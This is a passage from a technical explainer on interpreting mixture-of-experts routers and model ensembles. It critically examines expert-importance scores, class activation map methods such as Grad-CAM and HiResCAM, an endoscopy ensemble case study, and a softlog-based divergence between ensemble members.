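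If tokens were spread evenly, each of 128 experts would process 6.25% of them. We can learn little about the experts from this even split, just as we can learn little from equal weights that a designer fixes in advance.

### Gate values and the size of an expert's output

Removing experts is one way to test whether router statistics identify the important ones. Lasby and colleagues wanted to shrink models by deleting the least useful experts. Their method, REAP, gives each expert the score

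$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens for which the router chose expert $j$ and $\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ is the size of its output. As in score averaging, the weight counts only together with the output it multiplies.

The REAP score averages over only the tokens that an expert processed, which protects rare specialists. Suppose one expert handles 10% of tokens with a typical product of 0.2, and another handles 0.5% with a typical product of 1. The first contributes four times as much in total, but the second has five times the REAP score.

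Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with two simpler scores for each expert: how many times the router chose it and the total size of its outputs. The table gives average accuracy on coding benchmarks after each method deleted half of the experts.

| Model | Intact model | Number of selections | Total output size | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% | 30.8% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
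| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Counting selections was a very poor guide in the two largest models. Lasby and colleagues did not test gate values alone, so the comparison does not show how well those values would do. REAP also differs from total output size in two ways. It includes the gate value, and it averages instead of adding up.

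An expert's importance also depends on the data used to measure it. The scores in the table were calculated on computer code. When Lasby and colleagues calculated them on general web text instead, the compressed models' coding accuracy collapsed, and several produced no coherent output. Even with the scores calculated on code, deleting half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts lowered its accuracy on general multiple-choice questions from 72.1% to 50.3%.

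In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested REAP on five tasks at a web-hosting company, using a later version of the same Qwen model. Deleting a quarter of the experts lowered the pass rate for short descriptions of web domains by 13.0 percentage points. It also raised accuracy at extracting brand names by 3.9 points, because the original model too often answered that there was no brand. The same experts can therefore help on one task and harm performance on another.

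### A few experts can matter far more than their usage suggests

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a few experts can be essential. Disabling three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 59.86, compared with 8.71 when three random experts were disabled. When the model reasoned step by step, disabling the same three essential experts cut its score on a set of mathematics problems from 88.0% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached its output limit.

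Su and colleagues identified these "super experts" by comparing the largest output each expert produced. The three peaked at 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest expert reached 63.5. Their extreme outputs occur on the first token of a text and cause later layers to direct much of their attention to that token. The model needs this concentrated attention to work normally.

The router gives super experts exceptionally large scores on the first token. On other tokens it spreads its scores more evenly over the experts, so an average over a long text would largely hide the super experts' role, even though it is visible in the first-token scores.

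### Which experts the router chooses matters more than their exact weights

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) separates the router's choice of experts from the weights it gives them. Each test kept eight active experts per token. Discarding the weights but keeping the chosen experts raised perplexity by 49.7%. Choosing experts at random in proportion to the router's probabilities raised it by 310%, and choosing them uniformly at random raised it by 1,667%.

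The paper concludes that selection matters about six times as much as weighting, but this comparison uses perplexity, which exaggerates the difference because it is the exponential of the log loss. In log loss, the first two increases are 0.40 and 1.41, a ratio of about 3.5. Selection still matters more, so small differences in gate value among the chosen experts are weak evidence that those experts contribute different amounts.

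Researchers disagree about whether these choices reveal real specialists. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes one view in which experts are specialists with recognisable roles, and another in which routing mostly reflects how the network arranges its internal representations.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives evidence that some experts specialize. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of relevant words by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with geography lowered it by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak comparison, because with more than 1,000 experts in a layer the router would rarely have selected a random one anyway. Blocking two other experts, associated with numbers and discourse structure, had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts.

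*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applied a stricter test to the language model Command A+, and most of the apparent specialisation disappeared. It used routing statistics to pick 16 experts for each of six subjects, such as mathematics, code and Arabic. Under rules fixed in advance, a group counted as a specialised module only if disabling it harmed its own subject clearly more than disabling 16 random experts did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much.

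### What the experts that were not chosen would have contributed

Atto's objection to one-hot weights also applies at each input, because a gate value of zero does not show what an expert would have contributed if the router had chosen it. The router's scores show how close an expert came to being chosen. *RouterInterp* (2026) defines an expert's routing margin as its score minus the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. A margin just below zero means the expert narrowly missed selection, but not that its output would have resembled those of the chosen experts.

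The router may even give a low score to an expert that holds knowledge required for a correct answer. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) calls experts that the router passes over in this way "dormant". To find them, it removes each expert in turn on a set of examples, divides that expert's gate value among the others and measures how much the loss rises. An expert that proves important in this test may still get a low score on a new input.

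In hierarchical stacking, every member makes a prediction for every case, so the designer can compare them directly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same comparison would require running all 128 experts in a layer instead of eight, which takes 16 times as much expert computation. Even then, an expert might do badly on a token only because the router rarely sent it similar tokens during training.

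## What do class activation maps show about an ensemble's members?

A combination weight, whether constant or computed for each input, is a single number for each member, while a class activation map has a number for every region of an image. How the software computes the map and turns it into a picture determines whether it shows what a member's output depends on, and whether it shows how much the member counts.

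### From a class score to a heatmap

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps (CAMs) for convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as whiskers or a wheel, appears at each location. Let $A_r(u)$ be the strength of feature $r$ at location $u$, and let $Z$ be the number of locations.

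The original method requires a network that ends in two particular steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average. A final layer then multiplies the averages by class-specific weights $v_{r,c}$, adds them up and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias. Changing the order of the sums gives the score for class $c$ as

$$f_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u H_c(u), \qquad H_c(u) = \sum_r v_{r,c}\,A_r(u)$$

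The grid $H_c$ is the class activation map. Its average plus the bias equals the class score, so each value shows how much one location raises or lowers the score. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For the network ResNet-50 and an image 224 pixels wide, the grid is 7 by 7, so each value covers a square 32 pixels wide.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks with other final layers. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the feature maps, which measures how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all locations to get one weight per feature:

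$$\alpha_{r,c} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_r(u)}$$

Finally, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero:

$$G_c(u) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_r \alpha_{r,c}\,A_r(u)\Big)$$

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $v_{r,c}/Z$ at every location. Grad-CAM then gives the original map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

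### What the picture leaves out

Before displaying a map, the software usually removes negative values and divides the rest by the largest one. Suppose a network has four locations and a bias of 0.5 for the class "cat". Whiskers raise the cat score and grass lowers it.

| Image | Raw map | Cat score | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | 6, 2, −2, −2 | 1.5 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| Faint cat on faint grass | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |
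| Cat without grass | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |

The three pictures are identical, but if the score for "dog" is 2 each time, the network classifies only the last image as a cat. Rescaling hides how weak the evidence is in the faint image, and removing negative values hides the effect of the grass. The pictures also omit the bias, which supplies 0.5 of the faint image's score of 0.6 and does not come from any location. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the bias to zero, which hardly affected accuracy. To show which regions count against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest making a separate map with the sign of the gradients reversed.

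Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, found such errors in a network that told cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. The "dog" map for an image of a cat was brighter than the "dog" map for a correctly classified image of a dog. They put all the maps in a dataset on a common scale, instead of scaling each image's map separately, and kept the negative values. Across eight datasets, this raised the consistency between the maps' average brightness and the network's scores by 10.7% to 64.2%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because in networks that end in pooling and one layer, the average of the raw map equals the score minus the bias.

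A network can produce a clear map for a class to which it assigns a probability of almost zero. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The network gave "tiger cat" a probability of about $10^{-16}$ and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still marked the cat and the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map is not evidence that an ensemble member strongly supported a class.

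Maps for different classes are also hard to compare. The softmax function depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same pattern to every class's map would change all the maps but none of the probabilities. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, measured how much the maps for a network's two most probable classes overlap, counting locations above 20% of each map's maximum. On ImageNet the overlap was 84.4%, so a map for "husky" may look almost the same as one for "malamute". Subtracting one raw map from the other would show where the lead of class $c$ over class $d$ comes from:

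$$f_c - f_d = (b_c - b_d) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u \big(H_c(u) - H_d(u)\big)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues instead changed the network's last step so that its probabilities are sums over locations. Let $H'_c(u)$ be the raw map with the bias added back, and $\bar H'(u)$ its average over all classes. In CAPE, location $u$ contributes

$$\hat P_c(u) = \frac{e^{H'_c(u)}}{\sum_l e^{H'_l(u)}} \times \frac{e^{\bar H'(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\bar H'(u')}}$$

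The left fraction is the probability of class $c$ judged from that location, and the right fraction is the location's weight. The contributions from all locations add up to the probability of the class. The overlap between the top two classes fell to 11.0%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 74.4%. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that CAPE explains only the modified network, because the original sometimes chooses a different class.

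The ordinary maps overlapped by only 0.1% on a task with two classes of blood cell images, so the problem may mainly affect networks with many similar classes. CAPE stands for "CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble", but the ensemble's members are regions of one image within one network.

### Do maps mark what the network used?

Grad-CAM's averaging step can introduce another error. Suppose a feature is equally strong at two locations, and the final layer multiplies it by 2 at the first and by 0 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the two multipliers into a weight of 1 and marks both locations equally, although only the first affects the score.

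Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average and multiplying each value by its own gradient:

$$\sum_r \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_r(u)}\,A_r(u)$$

In the example, this gives 2 and 0 times the feature's strength. For any convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer, the resulting map provably consists of exactly the terms that the network adds up to get its score. On a set of everyday photographs, the average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and these exact ones ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, where zero is a perfect match.

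People could not have detected the error by looking at the maps. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for 18 of 20 kinds of object they more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object does not show whether an explanation is correct, since a network may recognise a boat from the water around it.

*Through the Static* (2025), which explains networks that classify malware from images of its code, uses HiResCAM because Grad-CAM averages gradients, which can blur the map. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer if the network ends in pooling and one fully connected layer, as many common networks do, including ResNets and DenseNets. If a network has several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show which regions the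 network used.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested such a network. They permanently cut the connections from the lower part of its last feature maps, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% for an uncut version. They also made two sets of 100 images. Each image showed one animal in the usable area and another of the same kind in the unusable area.

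| Method | Brightness in the unusable area, spliced photographs | Brightness in the unusable area, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Each percentage is the square root of the summed squared brightness in the unusable area, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the usable area, while EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. HiResCAM's maps, by contrast, were always dark over 61% of the image, but parts of that dark area did affect the output because each location in the last feature maps draws on a wide area of the image.

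In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens the Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a second, pixel-level map, produced maps that hardly changed when the parameters were random. Even Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure, because on one index of visual similarity it scored as high as the methods that failed.

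*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the task and the data. In its purpose-built tasks, each image contains several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation, the pixel-level method that Adebayo and colleagues had rejected, passed this version of the test.

A map can change when a network's parameters are randomised and still mark areas that don't affect the output. Grad-CAM passes this kind of check, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it marks such areas. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the check. It randomised its network's parameters, found that the maps changed greatly, and concluded that they mark what the network really uses, which the result does not establish.

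The most direct way to test whether a network relies on a region of an image is to cover the region and see how much the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 images. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's brightness and the change in score was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the regions in the same order. This was higher than 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, though still weak. A bright region is therefore a reasonable place to start testing, but its brightness alone doesn't show that the network relies on it.

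### Three ways to map an ensemble

The simplest approach is to draw a separate map for each member. However, each map is usually rescaled to the same peak brightness, regardless of the member's weight or confidence.

Another option is to add the members' maps together, multiplied by their combination weights. For an ensemble that averages scores, this can be exact. If every member ends in pooling and one layer, the ensemble's score for class $c$ is

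$$\sum_j w_j f_{j,c} = \sum_j w_j\, b_{j,c} + \sum_j \frac{w_j}{Z_j}\sum_u H_{j,c}(u)$$

The weighted raw maps therefore split the ensemble's score, except for the biases, among members and locations. Rescaling each map before adding them removes the differences in size between members. Suppose two members have equal weights, and their raw maps peak at 10 and 0.5. After rescaling, both maps peak at 1, so the two members appear equally influential even though one peak was 20 times as large as the other. If the ensemble averages probabilities, even the raw maps do not add up to its output, because the softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes.

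The remaining option is to treat the whole ensemble as one network and compute gradients from its combined output back to each member's feature maps. This accounts for the weights and the combination rule, but it has a flaw when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities.

An "ensemble map" can also be a combination of maps that several methods produce for a single network. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combined up to 11 methods in this way. It scored maps by how much the network's confidence changed after blurring the most and the least important pixels. In one example, the 11 methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172 for the same network and image. Differences between two members' maps are therefore meaningful only if the same method produced both.

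*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods and brightens the pixels on which they agree. But their agreement is weak confirmation if they share a flaw. The paper's main example combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and both highlighted the part of the image that the model could not use in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

### Gradients make confident members look unimportant

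Under probability averaging, a member's feature maps affect the ensemble's probability for class $c$, $\bar p_c$, only through the term $w_j\,p_{j,c}$, so the gradient begins with the factor $w_j$. The softmax function supplies the next factor. Raising the score for class $c$ raises its probability at the rate $p_{j,c}(1-p_{j,c})$, and raising the score of a rival class $l$ lowers it at the rate $p_{j,c}\,p_{j,l}$. Together these give

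$$\frac{\partial \bar p_c}{\partial A_j} = w_j\; p_{j,c}(1-p_{j,c}) \left(\frac{\partial f_{j,c}}{\partial A_j} - \sum_{l \neq c} \frac{p_{j,l}}{1-p_{j,c}}\,\frac{\partial f_{j,l}}{\partial A_j}\right)$$

where $A_j$ stands for any value in member $j$'s feature maps. The large bracket is the gradient of the member's lead for class $c$ over an average of the other classes. The ensemble multiplies it by the member's weight and by $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and approaches zero as the member becomes certain.

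A member that gives the class a probability of 0.6 has a factor of 0.24, while one that gives it 0.99 has a factor of 0.0099. With equal weights, the less confident member therefore counts about 24 times as much in the map. The table compares each member's share of the total factor with its share of the output.

| Members' probabilities for the class | Shares of the averaged probability | Shares of the total factor $p(1-p)$ |
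|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 64% and 36% | 26% and 74% |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 62% and 38% | 4% and 96% |

The last column gives each member's share of the ensemble's map, assuming the members' maps would otherwise be equally bright. Wherever the two members differ in the table, the one that supplies more of the probability supplies less of the map.

This happens because a gradient measures the effect of a small change. When a member already outputs 0.99, slightly stronger evidence can hardly raise the average. Dekdegue and colleagues describe a similar problem inside single networks, where saturated gradients leave parts of an object unmarked.

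Using the logarithm of the ensemble's probability doesn't help, because it divides every member's gradient by the same number, $\bar p_c$, and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The resulting gradients contain the same factors as the training signal in joint training with probability averaging. Those factors make sense in training, since a member that is already right has little left to learn, but they are misleading in a map that people read as a record of contributions.

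Score averaging avoids the problem if the gradient starts from the combined score, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar f_c}{\partial A_j} = w_j\,\frac{\partial f_{j,c}}{\partial A_j}$$

Each member's gradient is now its weight times the gradient of its own score, and its confidence has no separate effect. Members' maps can still differ in brightness for reasons unrelated to the decision. Suppose member A gives two classes scores of 20 and 19.5, and member B gives them 2 and −2. If neither member has a bias term, the raw map for the first class averages 20 for A and 2 for B. But the margin between the two scores is 0.5 for A and 4 for B, so B does far more to decide between the classes, even though its map is fainter. Mapping the margin instead of the class score removes this error.

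The size of a member's grid also affects how bright its map is. For networks that end in pooling and one layer, Grad-CAM's weights include the factor $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of locations in the grid. A member with a 14 by 14 grid therefore has a map four times fainter than a member with a 7 by 7 grid, even if both contribute equally to the score. Multiplying each member's map by its $Z$ corrects the difference.

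### Maps when one member dominates, when members agree and when they take turns

If one member has all the weight, the weighted sum and the combined gradient both reduce to that member's map, so Atto's objection applies to them too. Separate maps show something about a member with zero weight, but they may not show whether that member is a useful replacement or has failed. For example, a failed member that gives every class nearly the same score might have a raw map that never exceeds 0.01, but rescaling would make that map peak at 1, like any other.

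One member can also dominate when the weights are equal, as in the example of four members with margins of 20, 0, 0 and 0. Rescaling each member's map separately would make all four look equally active. If the designer instead computed gradients from the average of the members' probabilities, the dominant member's factor would be about two billionths and the others' would be 0.25. The map would then show almost only the three members that favored neither class.

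In ensemble A, both members always give the correct class a probability of 0.7, so the factors are equal and the combined gradient weights the members equally. Their maps can still differ, because two networks can reach the same probability from different parts of an image. The maps therefore provide information that the outputs don't, but it doesn't help to decide whether either member is redundant on these data.

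In ensemble B, the members alternate between outputs of 0.9 and 0.5. On every image, the combined gradient gives the member at 0.5 nearly three times the factor it gives the specialist at 0.9, which reverses their roles. Separate maps don't identify the specialist either, because a member at 0.5 in a two-class task may have strong evidence for both classes that cancels out. If its raw margin map has values of +3 and −3, removing the negative value leaves one bright spot that looks like confident support.

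### Agreeing about the region and agreeing about the decision

Two members can make the same decision from different regions of an image. One might recognise a boat from its hull and the other from the water. Both would recognise a boat at sea, but only the first could recognise one on a trailer. Their maps might reveal this difference, which would not appear in their outputs on ordinary photographs.

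Members can also use the same region and decide differently. The maps for a single network's two most probable classes overlapped by 84% on ImageNet, so two members that disagree about whether a dog is a husky or a malamute could easily have almost identical maps. Overlapping maps are therefore weak evidence that members agree. Li and colleagues note that, by default, existing methods draw the map for the class the network chose. When two members disagree, their default maps are for different classes, so a fair comparison requires drawing both maps for the same class.

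Separate maps are most useful for finding shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search. It was right on 82% of new images. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training data, accuracy rose to 90%. If every member depends on the same shortcut, their agreement does not protect against errors when the shortcut fails. Maps can suggest which region to check, and covering or altering that region in new images can show how many members depend on it.

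Maps may also help people judge members that make the same prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, for images that both classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16, the more accurate network, 1.27 points more reliable.

But the explanations were Guided Grad-CAM maps, and Adebayo and colleagues later found that randomising a network's parameters hardly changed these maps. The two networks also have different designs, so the workers may have responded to how each design renders an image. The result would be more relevant to ensembles if it held for two networks of the same design, one trained well and one badly.

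### An endoscopy ensemble with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2

Tsai and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Ensemble Learning with Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping*, present both weights and maps for an ensemble that classifies images of the digestive tract. They used 8,000 images in eight classes and kept a fifth for testing. They trained eleven networks, selected the best three and chose their weights by grid search.

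| Network | Accuracy by itself | Combination weight |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| VGG19 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Ensemble | 0.91 | |

VGG19 has half the weight of InceptionV3, although it is slightly more accurate by itself. InceptionV3 could complement DenseNet201 better than VGG19 does, or several settings could have been about equally good and the search returned one of them. The ensemble classifies about 16 more of the 1,600 test images correctly than DenseNet201 does, but the accuracies are rounded, so the difference could be much smaller.

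Tsai and Lee emphasise that the ensemble mistook fewer images of esophagitis (inflammation of the gullet) for a normal Z-line (the border between gullet and stomach) than InceptionV3 did, 49 compared with 62. But DenseNet201 alone also made 49 such errors, so the ensemble was no better than its best member on this problem.

They also tried "dynamic" weights that differ by class, calculated from predictions on the test images. Despite this advantage, accuracy was 89.4%, lower than with the fixed weights.

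Each network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging should do little harm here. The more serious problem is how the maps are combined. Tsai and Lee compare a plain average, a weighted average and a geometric mean. The weighted average is

$$H = \frac{\sum_j w_j H_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If the maps $H_j$ are already rescaled, as Grad-CAM maps usually are, this formula gives DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 the same influence on every image, including those that only one of them classifies correctly. The weights determine how bright each member's part of the map is, so the map isn't independent evidence that the weights are right.

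The geometric mean has a different bias, because a low value in one map can nearly erase a region that the other members relied on. If three maps have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 at some location, their plain average is 0.60 and their geometric mean is 0.20.

Tsai and Lee report that the ensemble's maps are more focused than those of its members. Averaging alone can produce this effect. With rescaled maps and these weights, a spot that only VGG19 marks has a brightness of at most 0.2, while a spot that all three members mark can reach 1. Averaging therefore makes shared regions stand out, whether or not they decided the outcome.

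Two of the paper's examples show how little the maps reveal about each member's contribution. In an image of a polyp, DenseNet201 was right, InceptionV3 and VGG19 were wrong, and the ensemble was right. DenseNet201 may not have been decisive, because the other two together might have been right without it. Suppose InceptionV3 gave "polyp" a probability of 0.40 and ulcerative colitis 0.45, while VGG19 gave "polyp" 0.40 and a normal cecum 0.45. Their weighted average would still be 0.40 for "polyp", and no other class could exceed 0.35. To find out whether DenseNet201 was decisive, one needs the other members' probabilities.

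In an image of esophagitis, DenseNet201 and VGG19 were wrong and the ensemble was right. Tsai and Lee label InceptionV3's prediction correct, but then explain how its scattered map led to an incorrect prediction. The map would fit either case. If InceptionV3 was right, its 40% weight may have been enough to make the ensemble right. If it was wrong, all three members were wrong, and their averaged probabilities could favour the right class only if they had chosen different wrong classes.

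They also show maps for 40 validation images, five from each class, and measure how the networks' confidence changes when only the marked regions remain visible. This tests whether those regions are enough to support the prediction, not which member contributed most to it. Li and colleagues add that such scores depend on the quality of both the network and the map.

Tsai and Lee judged the maps themselves, and they plan to ask outside specialists to check whether the marked regions make medical sense. Such a review could uncover shortcuts, but measuring each network's contribution would still require all three networks' probabilities for each image. Atto's proposed replacement for maps also starts from the members' outputs.

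## Does comparing each member's output with the ensemble's do better?

Atto's alternative to weights and maps is to measure how far each member's class probabilities are from the ensemble's on each input. Averaging these distances over a dataset gives one figure per member, and the individual distances can be plotted as a histogram. Every member makes a prediction for every input, so the measure covers members with zero weight too.

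### The DRAGONFLY ensemble

Atto tested the measure on an ensemble called DRAGONFLY. Its twelve members are small convolutional networks in six designs, which differ in the number of filters per layer. One design has a single wide layer, and the other five have three layers. Each design has a version with standard convolutions and a version with depthwise separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately before mixing the channels.

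Four intermediate combiners merge members' outputs into class probabilities of their own. A final combiner then takes all 16 sets of probabilities, twelve from the members and four from the intermediate combiners, and computes

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{ens}} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{16} \beta_b\, s(\mathbf{p}_b)\Big)$$

where the $\beta_b$ are learned weights and $s$ is a modified logarithm. Atto trains all the networks and combiners together, using only the loss of the final output.

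A member can therefore affect the result both directly and through an intermediate combiner, which makes any single weight hard to interpret. Suppose a member has a weight of 0.1 in the final combiner and 0.8 in an intermediate combiner, which itself has a weight of 0.5 in the final combiner. If $s$ were an ordinary logarithm, the member's total weight would be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, five times its direct weight. With Atto's modified logarithm, the total isn't fixed, because the strength of the indirect path changes with the input.

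### Why Atto modified the logarithm

With an ordinary logarithm, DRAGONFLY's rule would be a form of score averaging, since the logarithm of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a number that is the same for every class. But computers round very small probabilities to zero, which happens in single-precision arithmetic when a class's score is about 104 below the highest one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and one such value can make the loss and its gradients unusable.

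Without the logarithm, each combiner would apply a softmax to numbers that had already been through one, and Atto reports that training regularly diverged.

Atto's solution is a function of the form $\log(\alpha x + \beta)$ that equals −1 when the probability is zero and 1 when it is one. The first condition gives $\beta = 1/e$ and the second gives $\alpha = e - 1/e$, so

$$s(x) = \log\big((e - e^{-1})\,x + e^{-1}\big)$$

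This function, which Atto calls the softlog, also limits the effect of extreme confidence. In a two-class task, when a member's probability for one class rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the gap between the logarithms of its two probabilities triples from 4.6 to 13.8, but the gap between their softlogs rises only from 1.93 to 2.00. This should make it harder for one very confident member to dominate the ensemble, as happened in the ensembles of Webb and colleagues, although the learned weights can still grow.

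Software can also avoid the rounding problem by computing log probabilities directly from the raw scores. Atto does not compare the softlog with that method, so the experiments do not show that the softlog is necessary.

### From the softlog to a divergence

The usual way to measure how far one probability distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. Atto replaces the logarithm with the softlog and halves the result:

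$$D(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{q}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\big[s(p_k) - s(q_k)\big]$$

This one-way version can be negative, a flaw the KL divergence does not have. For probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) against (0.95, 0.05), it is −0.010, which is lower than its value of zero for two identical distributions.

The same flaw affects Atto's suggestion of using the softlog in the training loss. With an ordinary logarithm, a network minimises its expected loss by giving the true probabilities. The softlog would instead reward overconfidence. With two classes, if one is correct 80% of the time, the best output for it is 0.89, and if it is correct more than 88% of the time, the best output is 1.

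For the comparison with the ensemble, Atto averages the two directions, which simplifies to

$$D(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\big[s(p_k) - s(q_k)\big]$$

This symmetric softlog divergence cannot be negative, because the softlog rises with the probability and the two differences in each term therefore always have the same sign. It also cannot exceed one. Two softlogs differ by at most 2, and the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, so the total is at most ¼ × 2 × 2. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and one only when each puts all its probability on a different class.

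The upper limit is useful because the KL divergence has none. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a single probability near zero can dominate a KL score. Suppose an ensemble gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, and a member gives one class $10^{-10}$. The KL divergence of the ensemble from the member is 10.8, and rises to 22.3 if the member's probability for that class falls to $10^{-20}$. The softlog divergence is 0.25 in both cases.

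However, a bounded measure already existed, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithms have base 2. They add that bounded measures are less sensitive to disagreement, and that only experiments can show which measure works best for a given purpose.

### An experiment with hidden letters

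Atto calculated the divergences on a task with two classes, the letters I and O. The images are "encrypted", meaning that each letter is hidden in a dense visual texture. According to *Geometrons*, Atto's description of the dataset, people can sometimes see the shapes at this level of difficulty, but only with close attention. Each letter had 3,519 training images, 621 validation images and 460 test images, and training lasted 100 passes through the data.

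The results depend on the random numbers that start the training, so Atto trained the ensemble repeatedly and combined the runs into a score called "ability":

$$\text{ability} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{max} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\text{mean} + \text{median}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\text{min}$$

The ensemble's accuracy ranged from 77.7% in the worst run to 95.7% in the best, with a mean of 86.9% and a median of 84.5%. Reporting only the best run, which Atto criticises as common practice, would have hidden this range. But half of the ability score comes from the best run, so the score is higher than a typical result. The formula gives the ensemble an ability of 88.7%. Atto reports that figure in one place but gives 89.7% for the same experiment when comparing the ensemble with its members, and does not explain the difference.

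The table shows each member's ability and its average softlog divergence from the ensemble on the test images.

| Filters per layer | Ability, standard | Divergence, standard | Ability, separable | Divergence, separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (one layer) | 65.5% | 0.14 | 50.0% | 0.30 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 82.7% | 0.07 | 83.4% | 0.09 |
| 96, 64, 32 | 83.4% | 0.07 | 83.1% | 0.07 |
| 80, 48, 80 | 82.6% | 0.08 | 65.4% | 0.14 |
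| 48, 80, 48 | 88.3% | 0.07 | 86.3% | 0.07 |
| 32, 64, 96 | 74.1% | 0.10 | 89.5% | 0.06 |

The member closest to the ensemble is the separable network that widens from 32 to 96 filters, with an ability of 89.5%, 0.2 points below the ensemble's. The most distant member, the separable network with a single layer, has an ability of 50.0%, the same as guessing.

This last member's average divergence of 0.30 means that on some images it gave the higher probability to the letter the ensemble rated less likely. A network that gave each letter a probability of 0.5 on every image would also be right half the time, but its divergence from any output could not exceed 0.25. The member may have given the same letter nearly every time.

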